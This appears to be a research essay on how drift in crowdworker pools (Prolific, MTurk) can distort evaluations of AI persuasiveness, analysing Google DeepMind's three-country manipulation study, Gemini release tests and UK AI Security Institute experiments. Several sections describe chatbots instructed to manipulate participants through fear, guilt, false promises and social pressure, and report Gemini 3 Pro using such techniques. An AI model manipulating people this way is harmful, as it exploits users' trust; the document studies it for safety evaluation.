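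However, the effects averaged 73% of their pre-pandemic size. This average slightly overstates the effects because it leaves out four of the 69 estimates, which pointed in the opposite direction. In one experiment, which asked people to choose between profiles of immigrants with randomly varied features, the effects were 87% of their earlier size. For the other experiments, the figure was only 48%, according to a later list of corrections, *Errata for Peyton, Huber and Coppock (2022)*.

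The experiment closest to persuasion tested whether corrections change people's belief in false news stories. All six corrections had smaller effects than in the original study, and four of the differences were statistically significant.

Peyton and colleagues suspect that inattention made the effects smaller. Someone who doesn't read a message can't respond to it, so the measured effect shrinks in proportion to the share of such people. If a message moves attentive readers by 10 percentage points and 27% of the sample aren't paying attention, the measured effect will be 7.3 points. That share would account for the average loss. This is still a conjecture, because the data don't show whether existing participants became less attentive or less attentive people joined. Repeated experiments also tend to give smaller effects than the originals, partly because journals prefer to publish large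 ones, but Peyton and colleagues doubt that this is the main reason here. Other researchers had already repeated most of the experiments and found larger effects than Peyton and colleagues did.

### Prolific's TikTok influx

In July 2021, a TikTok video changed Prolific's membership within days. A teenager recommended the site as a way to make extra money, and about 4 million people watched. Prolific gained around 30,000 new members, many of them women in their twenties, according to the company's own account, *We recently went viral on TikTok* (Charalambides, 2021).

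Women had previously supplied about half of Prolific's responses. Prolific's co-founder Phelim Bradley told The Verge, in remarks that Futurism repeated, that their share rose to as much as 75% for a few days. A member of a Stanford research laboratory reported even more skewed samples, with about 85% women and an average age of around 21. According to Boing Boing's *Video by teenager on TikTok disrupts 4,600 survey studies* (2021), the influx disrupted about a third of the studies then active, although Bradley expected that researchers could save the vast majority of them.

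Before this, Prolific balanced its samples by age or gender only to protect data quality, and otherwise left the choice to researchers. Afterwards it refunded its fees for studies in which fewer than 25% of participants were men, temporarily stopped charging extra for samples that match the British or American population, and began work on a simpler way to balance a study. It also added a temporary filter that let researchers exclude anyone who had joined since the video.

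If the share of women in a sample rises by 25 percentage points, the effects on women and men have to differ by 4 points to change a persuasion score by 1 point. Hackenburg and colleagues found a gap of less than half that between people with low and high knowledge of an issue, so gender alone is unlikely to have changed a persuasion result much.

But the new members were also younger and had little experience of research, so a sample with equal numbers of men and women could still have contained far more beginners than before. Excluding recent members would have solved that problem but left only longer-standing members. Charalambides warned researchers that the new filter could affect how naive their participants were.

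### What practice does to an experiment

Researchers call people *naive* when they haven't seen an experiment's materials or methods before, and *non-naive* when they have. *Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes* (Chandler, Paolacci and colleagues, 2015) measured the difference by giving the same people the same experiments twice. The participants had completed 12 tasks online for a large replication project. A few days, a week or a month later, they repeated all 12, some in the same experimental condition as before and some in a different one.

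The Association for Psychological Science's *Watch Out for the Experienced Study Participant* reports that the average effect, measured as *Cohen's d*, fell from 0.82 to 0.63, a 23% drop. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation. The same people took part both times, so this is a within-person change.

The loss was greatest among people who switched conditions, possibly because they tried to answer consistently. In a well-known framing experiment, for example, participants choose between two ways of fighting a disease that threatens 600 people, and they prefer the safe option more often when the question describes lives saved than when it describes deaths. Someone who has seen both versions may notice that they offer the same choice and try to give the same answer. Chandler and colleagues also mention practice and a wish to perform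 in a certain way, but they had no direct evidence for any mechanism.

If persuasion studies lost as much, practice alone could hide a 25% improvement in a model. This is close to a worst case, because it assumes everyone in the second test had recently done the same study and nobody in the first test had.

Practice doesn't weaken every effect. Zwaan, Pecher and colleagues (2017), in *Participant Nonnaiveté and the reproducibility of cognitive psychology*, repeated nine well-known experiments on perception, memory and language with practised participants and found that the effects were no weaker. These tasks often depend on things people can't easily control, such as how fast they recognize a word. Saying how far you agree with a policy after reading an argument is more deliberate, so the framing experiments are a better guide to persuasion, though neither set of studies tested persuasion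 directly.

Practice on one task can also affect another. Woike (2019), in *Upon Repeated Reflection*, found that how long people had spent on MTurk influenced their answers to both a famous reasoning puzzle and similar ones. Changing the topic of a persuasion experiment may therefore not make an experienced participant naive again.

### A few people do much of the work

MTurk's high turnover suggests that it should have plenty of beginners. Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2019), in *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, checked this with records from TurkPrime, a service that had managed more than 100,000 MTurk studies. Each year from 2016 to 2018, about 80,000 to 85,000 Americans did at least one task through TurkPrime, and more than half of them were new.

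The newcomers did little of the work. The busiest 5.7% of workers completed 42.2% of all tasks, while the 72.4% who had done fewer than 1,000 tasks completed 12.3%. Robinson and colleagues attribute much of this imbalance to researchers, who commonly admit only workers with at least 100 completed tasks and a 95% approval rating. The 100-task minimum alone excludes about 35% of workers.

However, dropping the rules made almost no difference. When Robinson and colleagues opened a study to everyone on MTurk, only seven of about 250 participants had done fewer than 100 tasks, and 63% had done at least 5,000. Experienced workers are probably online more often and quicker to claim new tasks. To reach beginners, the researchers had to exclude anyone who had done 50 tasks or more.

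They then compared the beginners with a standard sample on three experiments. The first was the disease problem. In the second, participants estimated the height of Mount Everest after reading a figure of either 2,000 or 45,000 feet, which pulls guesses towards that figure. In the third, participants said whether they would sacrifice one person to save five, by diverting a runaway trolley in one version and by pushing a bystander in front of it in the other. In the table, the effect is the difference between the two versions of each question.

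| Experiment | Had seen it before: standard sample | Had seen it before: beginners | Effect: standard sample | Effect: beginners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease problem | 32.3% | 2.3% | 29.1 pp | 31.4 pp |
| Mount Everest | 5.6% | 3.1% | *d* = 1.36 | *d* = 1.30 |
| Trolley problem | 63.8% | 14.0% | 48.4 pp | 73.5 pp |

The trolley problem was the experiment most familiar to the standard sample, and the only one in which the two samples clearly differed. This fits the idea that people lose their first reaction to a question they have seen before, but it doesn't prove it, because the samples also differed in politics and religion. Democrats made up 30.6% of the beginners and 48.2% of the standard sample, and the beginners were more often Christian. Either difference could influence a moral choice. The comparison also shows that a small change in recruitment rules can alter both a pool's politics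 and its experience.

Participants' practice causes drift only if the average amount of it changes. A platform where veterans do two-thirds of the tasks every year will give smaller effects than one full of beginners, but comparisons between years will still be fair. A surge of new members or a stricter entry rule would change the average and make those comparisons unfair.

### Agreement between convenience and national samples

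Many political scientists would say these concerns about who takes part are exaggerated. MTurk and Prolific supply *convenience samples*, made up of people who are easy to recruit rather than randomly selected from the population, but experiments on them usually agree with experiments on national samples. Peyton and colleagues cite a decade of research supporting this view, including work by Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix, and mostly find the same in their own replications.

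Such different samples can produce similar results because many political messages seem to affect different groups in much the same way, in which case the mix of groups in a sample hardly matters. This is a strong reason not to discard a persuasion study merely because its participants were unusual.

It is less reassuring for a comparison of two models, because two samples can show an effect in the same direction but of different sizes. In a 2019 study that Peyton and colleagues describe, Coppock repeated 12 survey experiments and found that the median estimate on MTurk was 66% of the original. Some of that gap probably comes from exaggerated original estimates. But a developer may want to know whether a new model is 10% or 20% more persuasive than the last one, and can't tell if the samples differ by a third.

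The agreement also applies only to effects, not to average answers. Peyton and colleagues advise against using convenience samples to describe a population's opinions, and a model's average rating is such a description. Suppose women rate every model 0.4 points higher than men do on a scale from 1 to 7. If the share of women in the sample rises from 50% to 75%, every model's average rises by 0.1 points, but the gap between any two models stays the same.

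A change in who takes part can therefore distort an average rating more easily than it can distort a persuasive effect, because the average shifts even if the groups only use the scale differently. Platforms most often balance samples by age and gender, but there is better evidence that attention and familiarity with the materials change an effect.

### AI studies on the same platforms

Nearly all of this evidence predates tests of chatbots as persuaders. The experiments on practice and on agreement between samples mostly used short fixed texts, so everyone in a condition read the same words. A chatbot can adapt its argument to each person. That might reduce the differences between groups if it finds what works for each group, or increase them if some people tell it more than others do.

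The newer studies have tested the effect of who takes part more than the effect of how practised they are. Hackenburg and colleagues' results support the view that membership often matters little, although Akbulut and colleagues' results suggest that nationality is an exception.

Prolific claims in *The State of HUMAINE*, a summary of more than 100,000 human comparisons of AI answers, that demographics explain about 1% of how people judge. Even an effect that small could reverse the order of two closely matched models if the mix of raters changed. If half the raters prefer model A 55% of the time and the other half prefer it 45% of the time, group membership explains exactly 1% of the variation in their choices. If the first group then grew from 50% of the pool to 75%, model A's share of the votes would rise from 50% to 52.5%.

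Prolific is also changing its membership again. Osbourne (2026) reports in *What's New* that the pool was growing at a record pace in April 2026 and that applicants pass more than 50 checks, including identity verification, before they see a study. Prolific promises researchers twice their money back if its checks identify a participant as an AI agent, provided the study was built in Qualtrics, a survey tool. It also gives its best-performing members priority access to studies and excludes poor performers. These measures should improve attention, but each time Prolific tightens them, it also changes who reaches a study in ways that a demographic table doesn't record.

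Meanwhile, AI research has become ordinary work for Prolific's members. Some judge AI outputs for the company's own experiments, and others talk to persuasive chatbots. Denison (2026), in *How a leading AI research organization ran one of the largest AI behavioral experiments*, describes a single persuasion project that recruited more than 76,000 people in nine weeks for over 91,000 conversations. For comparison, the Stanford researcher estimated Prolific's whole American pool at about 80,000 people in 2021, after the TikTok influx had doubled it.

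Members can't have had much practice at being persuaded by chatbots before such studies existed, so the average amount must have risen, even if their general experience of research has stayed the same. Since February 2016, researchers have been able to select Prolific members by their number of past studies (Damer, 2016, *New prescreening filter*), but that number doesn't show what the studies were about. A member who had completed 200 consumer surveys would look more practised than one who had completed ten chatbot debates.

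## Google DeepMind's manipulation study in three countries

Participants' nationality seems to affect the results of persuasion experiments, although other changes in who takes part often make little difference. The evidence comes from the study by Akbulut and colleagues, which Google DeepMind released in March 2026. It consisted of nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro, one for each combination of three countries and three topics (public policy, finance and health). The 10,101 participants came from crowdwork platforms, with 3,590 in the United Kingdom, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India.

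Results differed clearly between the three countries. An AI may persuade people more in some countries than in others, or people in some countries may more readily sign petitions, part with money or choose extreme answers. Comparing participants with a control group from the same country would remove most of the effect of these habits, but not a difference in persuadability.

### From the first rating to the donation

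An American in the policy experiment might have had to judge whether local police should be allowed to use live facial recognition in public. They rated their support from 0 to 100, and software then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

- They turned over six cards that all argued for the same side. The cards claimed to summarize opinions from the top Google Search results.
- They chatted with an AI that had hidden instructions to win them over to one side using particular manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and pressure to conform.
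- They chatted with an AI that had the same hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. Its instructions ruled out inventing facts or deceiving the participant.

The conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Afterwards, participants rated the policy again and saw a petition that matched their final view, supposedly from a local non-profit. They could also donate some or all of a $3 bonus, in steps of 10%. The non-profit didn't exist, and participants couldn't leave the browser window to look it up. The study ended with a questionnaire and a debriefing.

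The questionnaire asked participants about their knowledge of AI and their attitudes towards it. Their answers could help researchers notice a change in the pool if the study were repeated. But participants answered after the conversation, which may have affected what they thought of AI.

The experiments on the other two topics had the same design. In the finance experiment, participants divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a $1 bonus on their choice. In the health experiment, they chose between two invented supplements and could give up part of their bonus for a trial supply.

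Akbulut and colleagues turned the ratings into two yes-or-no measures. People who started on the opposite side from the persuader counted as having *flipped* if their final rating crossed 50. Everyone else counted as having *strengthened* their belief if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the persuader's end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

Because of these thresholds, the results depend on where people start. If an AI raises everyone's rating by 15 points, a person who starts at 40 ends at 55 and has flipped, but a person who starts at 30 ends at 45 and hasn't. If a later pool started with stronger opinions, flips would become rarer even if the AI moved people just as far. Flips among card readers would probably become rarer too, but not necessarily by the same proportion.

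### Odds ratios against the cards

In the policy experiments, 553 card readers started on the opposite side from their cards, and 174 of them flipped. Among the 508 people who started on the opposite side from the AI without manipulation instructions, 232 flipped. The *odds* are the number who flipped divided by the number who didn't:

- **Cards:** 174 ÷ 379 = 0.46
- **AI:** 232 ÷ 276 = 0.84

The *odds ratio* is 0.84 ÷ 0.46, or 1.83. A ratio of 1 would mean that the AI and the cards did equally well. An odds ratio makes the change in probability sound larger than it is. Here 45.7% of people flipped with the AI and 31.5% with the cards, so the AI made flipping 1.45 times as likely.

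The table gives the odds ratios for all three countries combined. In each cell, the first number is for the AI with instructions to manipulate and the second is for the AI without them.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped belief | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Strengthened belief | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Signed the petition or asked for expert advice | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
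| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health, where the version without manipulation instructions strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. It usually affected people's behavior less than their beliefs. Finance was the only area where it significantly changed whether people committed money.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the AI's responses contained a manipulative technique when it was instructed to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it wasn't, but none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two conditions. A language model counted the techniques, so drift in human raters couldn't have affected the count. However, that language model agreed with human labels only 57% of the time on a set of deliberately difficult cases.

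### Persuadability or habit

Akbulut and colleagues tested whether each of the four outcomes was equally common in all three countries, separately for each of the three topics. The rates differed in all 12 cases. In pairwise comparisons, India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 cases. The UK and the US were more alike, with no significant difference in 7 of the 12 comparisons in the appendix (the count is 9 of 14 in the main text).

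These tests combined all three conditions, so about a third of the people in them had never talked to the AI. If Indians donate more often than Britons regardless of what they have just read, the tests will show a difference between the countries even if the AI has no effect in either.

The health results suggest that this is much of the explanation. The AI hardly affected whether people gave up their bonus for a supplement. About 10.5% did so after talking to it and 9.7% after reading the cards. Yet the differences between countries on this outcome were among the largest. Akbulut and colleagues show each country's rate only in a chart, but the sample sizes, total number of buyers and published test results together imply rates of about 4% in the UK, 7% in the US and 23% in India. Even if the AI had influenced nobody outside India, its advantage over the cards would account for only about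 2 of the 19 percentage points between India and the UK.

The cards complicate this because they were also written to persuade. Indian participants might have been more open to any argument for a supplement, whether it came from a card or a chatbot. Measuring how much of the gap existed before any persuasion would require a group that saw no argument.

The belief measures also fit poorly with the idea that people in one country are simply easier to persuade. In policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to commit money or take the other action, but less likely to strengthen their beliefs. Differences between countries were less clear for flips than for strengthened beliefs. The only two comparisons that failed to separate India from another country were for flips in policy and finance, both with the UK. One possible reason is that people in some countries may be more willing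 to give extreme ratings, which would affect strengthened beliefs more because they require a move towards the end of the scale, while a flip only requires crossing the middle.

The experiments also differed between countries. Americans considered facial recognition, public broadcasting or work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Indians considered farm subsidies, a national minimum wage or employment rights for gig workers. The risky fund could gain or lose 30% or more in the Indian version, compared with 25% or more in the British and American version. Indian participants had a bonus of ₹180 to donate from, while Americans had $3. Adapting the tasks made them realistic, but differences in results between countries may partly reflect differences in the tasks.

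Recruitment could also matter, because crowdworkers in India and Britain may differ more in experience, education or income than the two countries' general populations do. The methods section states only that participants came from crowdwork platforms. According to the acknowledgements, a separate group collected the Indian data.

The obvious way to settle the question is to calculate the AI's odds ratio separately for each country, against that country's own card readers. Nobody can do this from the published tables, because they give results by condition or by country, but not by both at once. Akbulut and colleagues say they aim to release their data, which would make the calculation quick. Until then, the study shows that average behaviour differs between countries but not that persuadability does, so it is weaker evidence for an exception than it first appears.

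### An unchanged model with a different mix of countries

The policy donations illustrate how much a change in the mix of countries could matter. Across all conditions, 496 of 3,603 participants (13.8%) donated in line with the side the AI or the cards had supported. Working back from the test results again gives rates of about 9% in the UK, 13% in the US and 20% in India.

Indians made up 28% of this sample. Without them, the overall donation rate would have been about 11%. If half the sample had been Indian and the rest split equally between Britain and America, the rate would have been about 16%. A developer who tracked only this rate could therefore see it rise by nearly half without any change to the model.

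With the two AI conditions combined, the odds ratio for donations was 1.25. How it would change depends on where the AI had its effect. The table shows what it would become under three assumptions, each of which fits the published totals.

| Where the AI had an effect | Sample as tested | No Indian participants | Half Indian participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally in all three countries | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
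| Only in India | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| Only in the UK and the US | 1.25 | 1.47 | 1.15 |

If the AI multiplied the odds of donating by the same amount in every country, the mix of countries would barely affect the odds ratio, because the donation rates among card readers and people who talked to the AI would rise and fall together. The difference between the two rates would vary more, from about 2.1 percentage points without Indian participants to about 2.8 if they were half the sample, because the same odds ratio produces a bigger difference where donations are more common.

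The other two rows show deliberately extreme changes in the mix of countries. In one, removing the Indian participants eliminates the AI's effect. But every figure in the table lies within the 95% interval of roughly 0.98 to 1.58 that Akbulut and colleagues report for each AI condition. With about 1,200 people in a condition, chance alone could move this measure as much as a drastic change in the mix of countries. The mix could matter more for beliefs about finance, where the AI's effect was far larger, but the same calculation isn't possible there because the published tables don't give the number of eligible people in each country.

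### Manipulation tests in Gemini releases

Google also uses this protocol to help decide whether its models are safe to release. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, describes it as the foundation for the company's manipulation tests, including those on Gemini 3 Pro. That model's report, published in November 2025, before the three-country study, describes a smaller version of the policy experiment. The report plots results only from participants in the UK, so nationality can't explain its finding of no significant difference between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

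It is less clear whether Google DeepMind tested the two models at the same time on the same pool of participants. It gives 421 participants in the AI condition and 189 in the card condition "for each model", but those numbers add up to the 610 participants in the whole study. The numbers would fit if about 210 people talked to each model and both models shared one group of card readers, which would make the comparison concurrent. But the three-country study also used a split of roughly two to one, for a single model with two sets of instructions. Google also tested several versions of Gemini 3 Pro during development, so the results may come from more than one round of testing.

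Even a concurrent comparison of this size could easily miss an improvement. In the later policy experiments, about 43% of the people who talked to the AI without manipulation instructions had started on the opposite side from it. At that rate, only about 90 people per model could have flipped, and the share who flipped would have had to differ between the models by about 15 percentage points to be statistically significant. That is roughly the AI's entire advantage over the cards in the worked example above, so the new model would have needed to double its predecessor's advantage.

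There is some reason to think that the two models really were similarly persuasive, even though Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the three-country study, instructions that more than tripled the use of such techniques had no clear effect on the policy outcomes, so a model can use them more often without changing more minds.

Google tested the next model in February 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), a short safety and performance summary, reports a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for changes in belief, which it describes as the same as Gemini 3 Pro's result and below the alert threshold. The card doesn't give the number of participants, how Google recruited them or which countries they lived in. It also doesn't say whether Google ran Gemini 3 Pro again or reused its earlier figure. If Google reused the figure, pool drift could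 have hidden an improvement.

A maximum is also a poor number to compare between tests, because the highest of several estimates tends to be inflated by chance, especially in small studies. For Gemini 3 Pro, the three-country study found a maximum of 4.76, for strengthened beliefs about finance. If the earlier 3.6 came from the British policy test, the closest equivalent in the three-country study would be 2.10. Those differences could reflect the topic, the countries, the participants or the exact version of the model. Since one model's result varied considerably between Google's own tests, an identical figure for two models is weak evidence that they are equally persuasive.

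An error in one of these tests could affect decisions about several models. Under Google's policy, if a model stays below the alert threshold, the company can assume that models developed before the next regular test won't reach the critical capability level. It tests at fixed intervals and when it detects a significant jump in capability. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite*, the card for a later, smaller model, refers to the Gemini 3.1 Pro evaluation in its section on severe risks. If that evaluation underestimated the model because the participants were unusually hard to persuade, the error would carry over to later releases.

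Google has published the materials for the three-country study, so other researchers can run several models through the same tasks with the same pool of people. Google plans to extend its research to audio, video and images, and to AI that can take actions. It is also looking for an ethical way to test persuasion on deeply held personal beliefs, where people might be more susceptible. New formats and topics would make the tests more realistic, but they would also change the scores, so Google would have to rerun an older model with each change.

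## The UK AI Security Institute's persuasion experiments and returning participants

Google DeepMind's reports don't make clear whether two models were tested on the same people. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that researches the risks of advanced AI, has described more fully who took part in its persuasion experiments. Two of its projects recruited from Prolific between December 2024 and May 2026. In both, many participants returned for further conversations, so the results offer some evidence about what happens when researchers use the same pool repeatedly.

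### How many people came back

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models. The researchers instructed the models to persuade participants of a given position, using a strategy chosen at random from eight, such as telling stories or presenting facts. They measured persuasive effects against a control group, on a scale from 0 to 100.

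The experiments collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, according to a correction in *Science*. The journal's original article gave 76,977 as the number of participants. Denison's figure of more than 76,000 people for one persuasion project on Prolific seems to refer to the same work, so it too would count returning participants more than once.

The three experiments collected 29,560, 27,605 and 19,812 responses from 42,357 people in total. If nobody entered the same experiment twice, 29,560 of those people took part in the first experiment and the other 12,797 joined in the second or third. The second and third experiments collected 47,417 responses, so about 73% of them came from people who had taken part in an earlier experiment.

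Comparing the first experiment with the later ones therefore largely means comparing beginners with returning participants. If effects on returning participants shrank by the 23% that Chandler and colleagues measured for repeated experiments, the average persuasive effect in the later experiments would be about 17% smaller (0.73 × 23%). The actual reduction is probably smaller than that, because most people would have discussed a new issue each time.

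### The same version of GPT-4o in three experiments

The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was used in all three experiments, which allows a rough check of this. In the first experiment, a 200-word message written by the model moved readers by 6.1 percentage points (pp), and a conversation with it moved people by 2.9 pp more, for a total of about 9.0 pp. In the third, a conversation with the same version moved people by 8.6 pp, only 5% less.

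The first figure is uncertain because Hackenburg and colleagues also describe the conversation as 41% more persuasive than the message, which would put the conversation's effect at about 10.1 percentage points and the fall at 15%. The topics also changed, from ten issues in that part of the first experiment to 697 in the third. The comparison is therefore consistent with practice having almost no effect or a fairly large one.

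The third experiment also included a newer version of GPT-4o from March 2025, which moved people by 11.8 pp. This was a concurrent comparison, so practice can't explain the newer version's lead of 3.1 pp. A researcher who had tested only the new version in the third experiment would have had to compare it with the old version's result from the first:

| Old version's effect in the first experiment | Apparent gain | Gain in the concurrent comparison | Difference |
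|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 pp | 2.7 pp | 3.1 pp | −0.4 pp |
| 10.1 pp | 1.7 pp | 3.1 pp | −1.5 pp |

The last column combines the effects of different participants, different topics and chance. In the worse case, these effects would have hidden almost half of a real improvement, but rerunning the old version removed the problem.

GPT-4.5, another OpenAI model, appeared in the second and third experiments, but it is a poor basis for comparing them because its answers seem to have changed. When it was told to rely on information, 56% of its claims were accurate in the second experiment and 72% in the third. With the other strategies, the figures were 70% and 82%. A language model with web search checked the claims, so a change in human standards can't explain the difference, and both experiments drew on the same 697 issues. OpenAI may have altered the model without changing its name, or the automatic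 checker may have found different sources.

Hackenburg and colleagues allowed for differences between experiments when they tested whether larger models are more persuasive. They first estimated each model's persuasive effect, then related the effects to the computing power used in training, with a separate constant for each experiment. The constant absorbs anything that shifts every model's effect in that experiment by the same number of points, including a general rise in participants' resistance.

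This was sensible because the smallest models appeared only in the first experiment, where people were new to the project. If practice makes people harder to persuade, those models were tested on the people who were easiest to persuade, and an analysis without the constants would have underestimated the advantage of size. With the constants included, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of about 1.6 percentage points.

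### AI and human persuaders in the same sessions

The institute's 2026 project, which tested AI against human persuaders, relied on returning participants even more. Hackenburg and colleagues collected 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people in four experiments. The first three experiments account for 16,088 of the conversations but just 4,055 of the people, so only about a quarter of those conversations were a participant's first. The researchers wanted the largest samples that the Prolific pool, their timetable and their budget would allow, so they had good reason to let people return.

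The design gave AI and human persuaders the same mixture of beginners and returning participants. The experiments opened in four-hour sessions, with human and AI persuaders available at the same time. Software randomly assigned each participant a partner on arrival, so earlier visits did not affect which kind of partner they got.

Participants assigned to a human persuader had to wait until one was free, and some never got a partner. Hackenburg and colleagues found that neither the longer wait nor the unmatched participants altered AI's advantage. In the first two experiments, people were also more likely to drop out of conversations with humans, but AI's advantage remained even under unfavourable assumptions about who had left.

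Participants didn't learn whether their partner was a human or an AI. The researchers didn't ask them afterwards which they thought it was, because most people took part in several conversations and the question could have influenced the later ones. This avoids one kind of practice effect, although people may still have become suspicious after a few visits.

AI was more persuasive than every group of humans it faced: ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, elite debaters, coached elite debaters, and professional canvassers. The 19 canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations over their careers. They moved people by 6.9 pp compared with the neutral chat, and AI beat them by 5.9 pp. Coached debaters could match an AI only when it was limited to human writing speed and message length.

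### What the statistical checks can detect

In simplified form, the main analysis, with its adjustment for earlier conversations, is:

final attitude = starting attitude + issue + type of persuader + *b* × earlier conversations + differences between individuals + error

The coefficient *b* captures a change in final ratings that is the same for everyone with a given amount of experience. If returning participants gave slightly higher ratings after any conversation, even a neutral one, *b* would account for that. But the model has only one average effect for each type of persuader, so it doesn't show whether that effect changes with experience.

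Suppose AI moves beginners by 16 pp and people with three earlier conversations by 12 pp, while the neutral chat moves nobody. With equal numbers in both groups, the model would estimate an AI effect of about 14 pp. Controlling for the number of earlier conversations wouldn't raise this estimate to the beginners' 16 pp. Detecting the fall would require an interaction term, which lets the effect of AI change with each additional conversation.

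Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI's advantage over humans held when the analysis was restricted to each person's first session. It also held in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined. The first-session result is more useful for judging the effect of practice. Agreement between subgroups doesn't reveal much about that effect, because a subgroup defined by age or political views can contain both beginners and people on their fifth visit.

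The 2026 project also pooled its experiments, although the human persuaders changed between them. For example, coached debaters appeared in the second experiment and canvassers in the third. If participants became harder to persuade between the two, canvassers would look worse than coached debaters even if they were equally skilled. AI took part throughout, so its pooled average would also include conversations from before the canvassers joined.

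Hackenburg and colleagues repeated the pooled analysis with a constant for each experiment and reached the same conclusions. The outcome in this analysis is each person's final attitude, so the constant, like a control group, can't correct for a fall in persuadability. The 2025 project's analysis of model size used the persuasive effect itself as the outcome, so its constant could absorb a general fall in effects.

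The separate results for each experiment avoid this difficulty because they compare AI and human persuaders who met the same pool of participants at the same time. For example, the canvassers' deficit of 5.9 pp is good evidence that AI was better than those canvassers. Comparing the canvassers' score of 6.9 pp with a score that debaters achieved months earlier would be less reliable.

### What remains of an earlier conversation

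In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone who had had a persuasive or neutral chat to a follow-up survey. People from the first three experiments again rated the policies they had discussed, a median of ten months later for the first two experiments and five months later for the third. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, and the human persuaders' effects had also shrunk considerably.

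The researchers hadn't preregistered this follow-up, and people who answer an invitation after so long may be unusual. Still, the result fits the 2025 project, in which Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first experiment after one month and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. The table applies those shares to an effect of 12.9 percentage points.

| Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left | Amount left |
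|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9 pp |
| One month (2025 project) | 36–42% | 4.6–5.4 pp |
| Five to ten months (2026 project) | 15% | 1.9 pp |

The two projects used different models and issues, so the table is only a rough guide to how persuasion fades, but most of the loss seems to come early. If people kept losing 60% of what remained every month, only about 1% would be left after five months, far less than the 15% in the follow-up. A participant who returns within days could therefore retain much more of an earlier change than someone who returns after half a year, though the follow-ups came too late to measure how much more.

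This leftover affects a returning participant's starting point. For example, someone might rate the monarchy 50, talk to an AI that defends it, and end at 63. A month later, their rating might be 55. If they discuss the monarchy again, they will first give a new starting rating, so the researchers won't mistake the 5 leftover points for new persuasion. But the person has less room to move up the scale and may already have accepted the arguments they found most convincing.

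A rough calculation suggests that the change in starting point matters little for the comparison between AI and humans. AI's advantage was 5 pp smaller at the 75th percentile of initial agreement than at the 25th. If those percentiles were 50 points apart, the advantage would shrink by 0.1 pp for each extra point of initial agreement. Five leftover points would then reduce it by 0.5 pp, and 1.9 points by 0.2 pp.

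Even that loss would apply only to people who discussed the same issue again. Within each experiment, every session was on a new issue, but the first three experiments of the 2026 project all used the same ten policies. In the first version of the paper, Hackenburg and colleagues stated that no participant saw the same issue twice. In the revised version, they limit this claim to a single experiment and acknowledge that some people could discuss an issue again in a later one. Judging by the follow-up dates, the first two experiments were close together, so some repeats may have come after a fairly short gap.

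What returning participants remember may affect a second conversation more than where their rating ended up after the first. In the 2026 project, AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and persuaders who made more claims tended to change more minds. In the 2025 project, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion. If persuasion depends on new information, a second conversation about the monarchy should be less effective because participants have already heard some of the facts. That could be true even of someone whose rating has returned to exactly 50. The follow-up measured attitudes, so it can't show how many of the arguments people still remembered.

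Changing the issue avoids most of this repetition, but earlier conversations can still affect later ones. If an AI persuades someone to support higher welfare spending in a conversation about child benefit, that person may start the next conversation, about immigration and public services, from a different position. Returning participants also know from practice that their chat partner will probably argue for something and that the same three questions will follow, and they may adjust their answers to look consistent.

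Random assignment spreads attitudes and remembered arguments from earlier sessions evenly across the AI, human and neutral groups, so the comparison within a session stays fair. But the measured effects still depend partly on the participants' history.

### AI's lead over humans and AI's effect in a fresh pool

The evidence that AI out-persuades humans doesn't depend on participants who had practice from earlier sessions. AI and human persuaders talked to the same participants, and AI was already ahead in participants' first sessions. AI also did better in the fourth experiment, in which people had only one session each and were asked to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The project's totals imply that all but about 20 of that experiment's roughly 2,900 participants were new to the project. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised donations by 17.2 percentage points of the bonus,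 and professional canvassers raised them by 6.4 points.

The fourth experiment measured donations rather than attitudes and used a single AI model, so it can't show that the AI's lead on political issues is the same size among beginners. The 2025 project had also held persuasive conversations with tens of thousands of British Prolific members, and some of them could easily have been counted as beginners when they joined the 2026 project a few months later. But the result would reverse among beginners only if practice weakened the human persuaders' influence much more than the AI's, and the first-session check gives no sign of that.

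The size of AI's effect in a fresh pool is much harder to estimate. In the first two experiments of the 2026 project, AI moved people by about 14 pp. If the effect was 23% smaller in the three-quarters of conversations with returning participants, it would be about 17 pp for complete beginners. But 14 pp could also be too high for an ordinary newcomer, because people who enjoy political conversations and like hearing new arguments may be more likely to return, while those who dislike being persuaded may leave after one session.

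Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argue that the relative performance of models and strategies in the 2025 project probably carries over to other populations, even if the exact size of an effect differs. Weighting the results to match the British population by age, sex and education made no important difference. But these weights don't correct for how many persuasive chatbots participants have already talked to, which can't be inferred from these traits.

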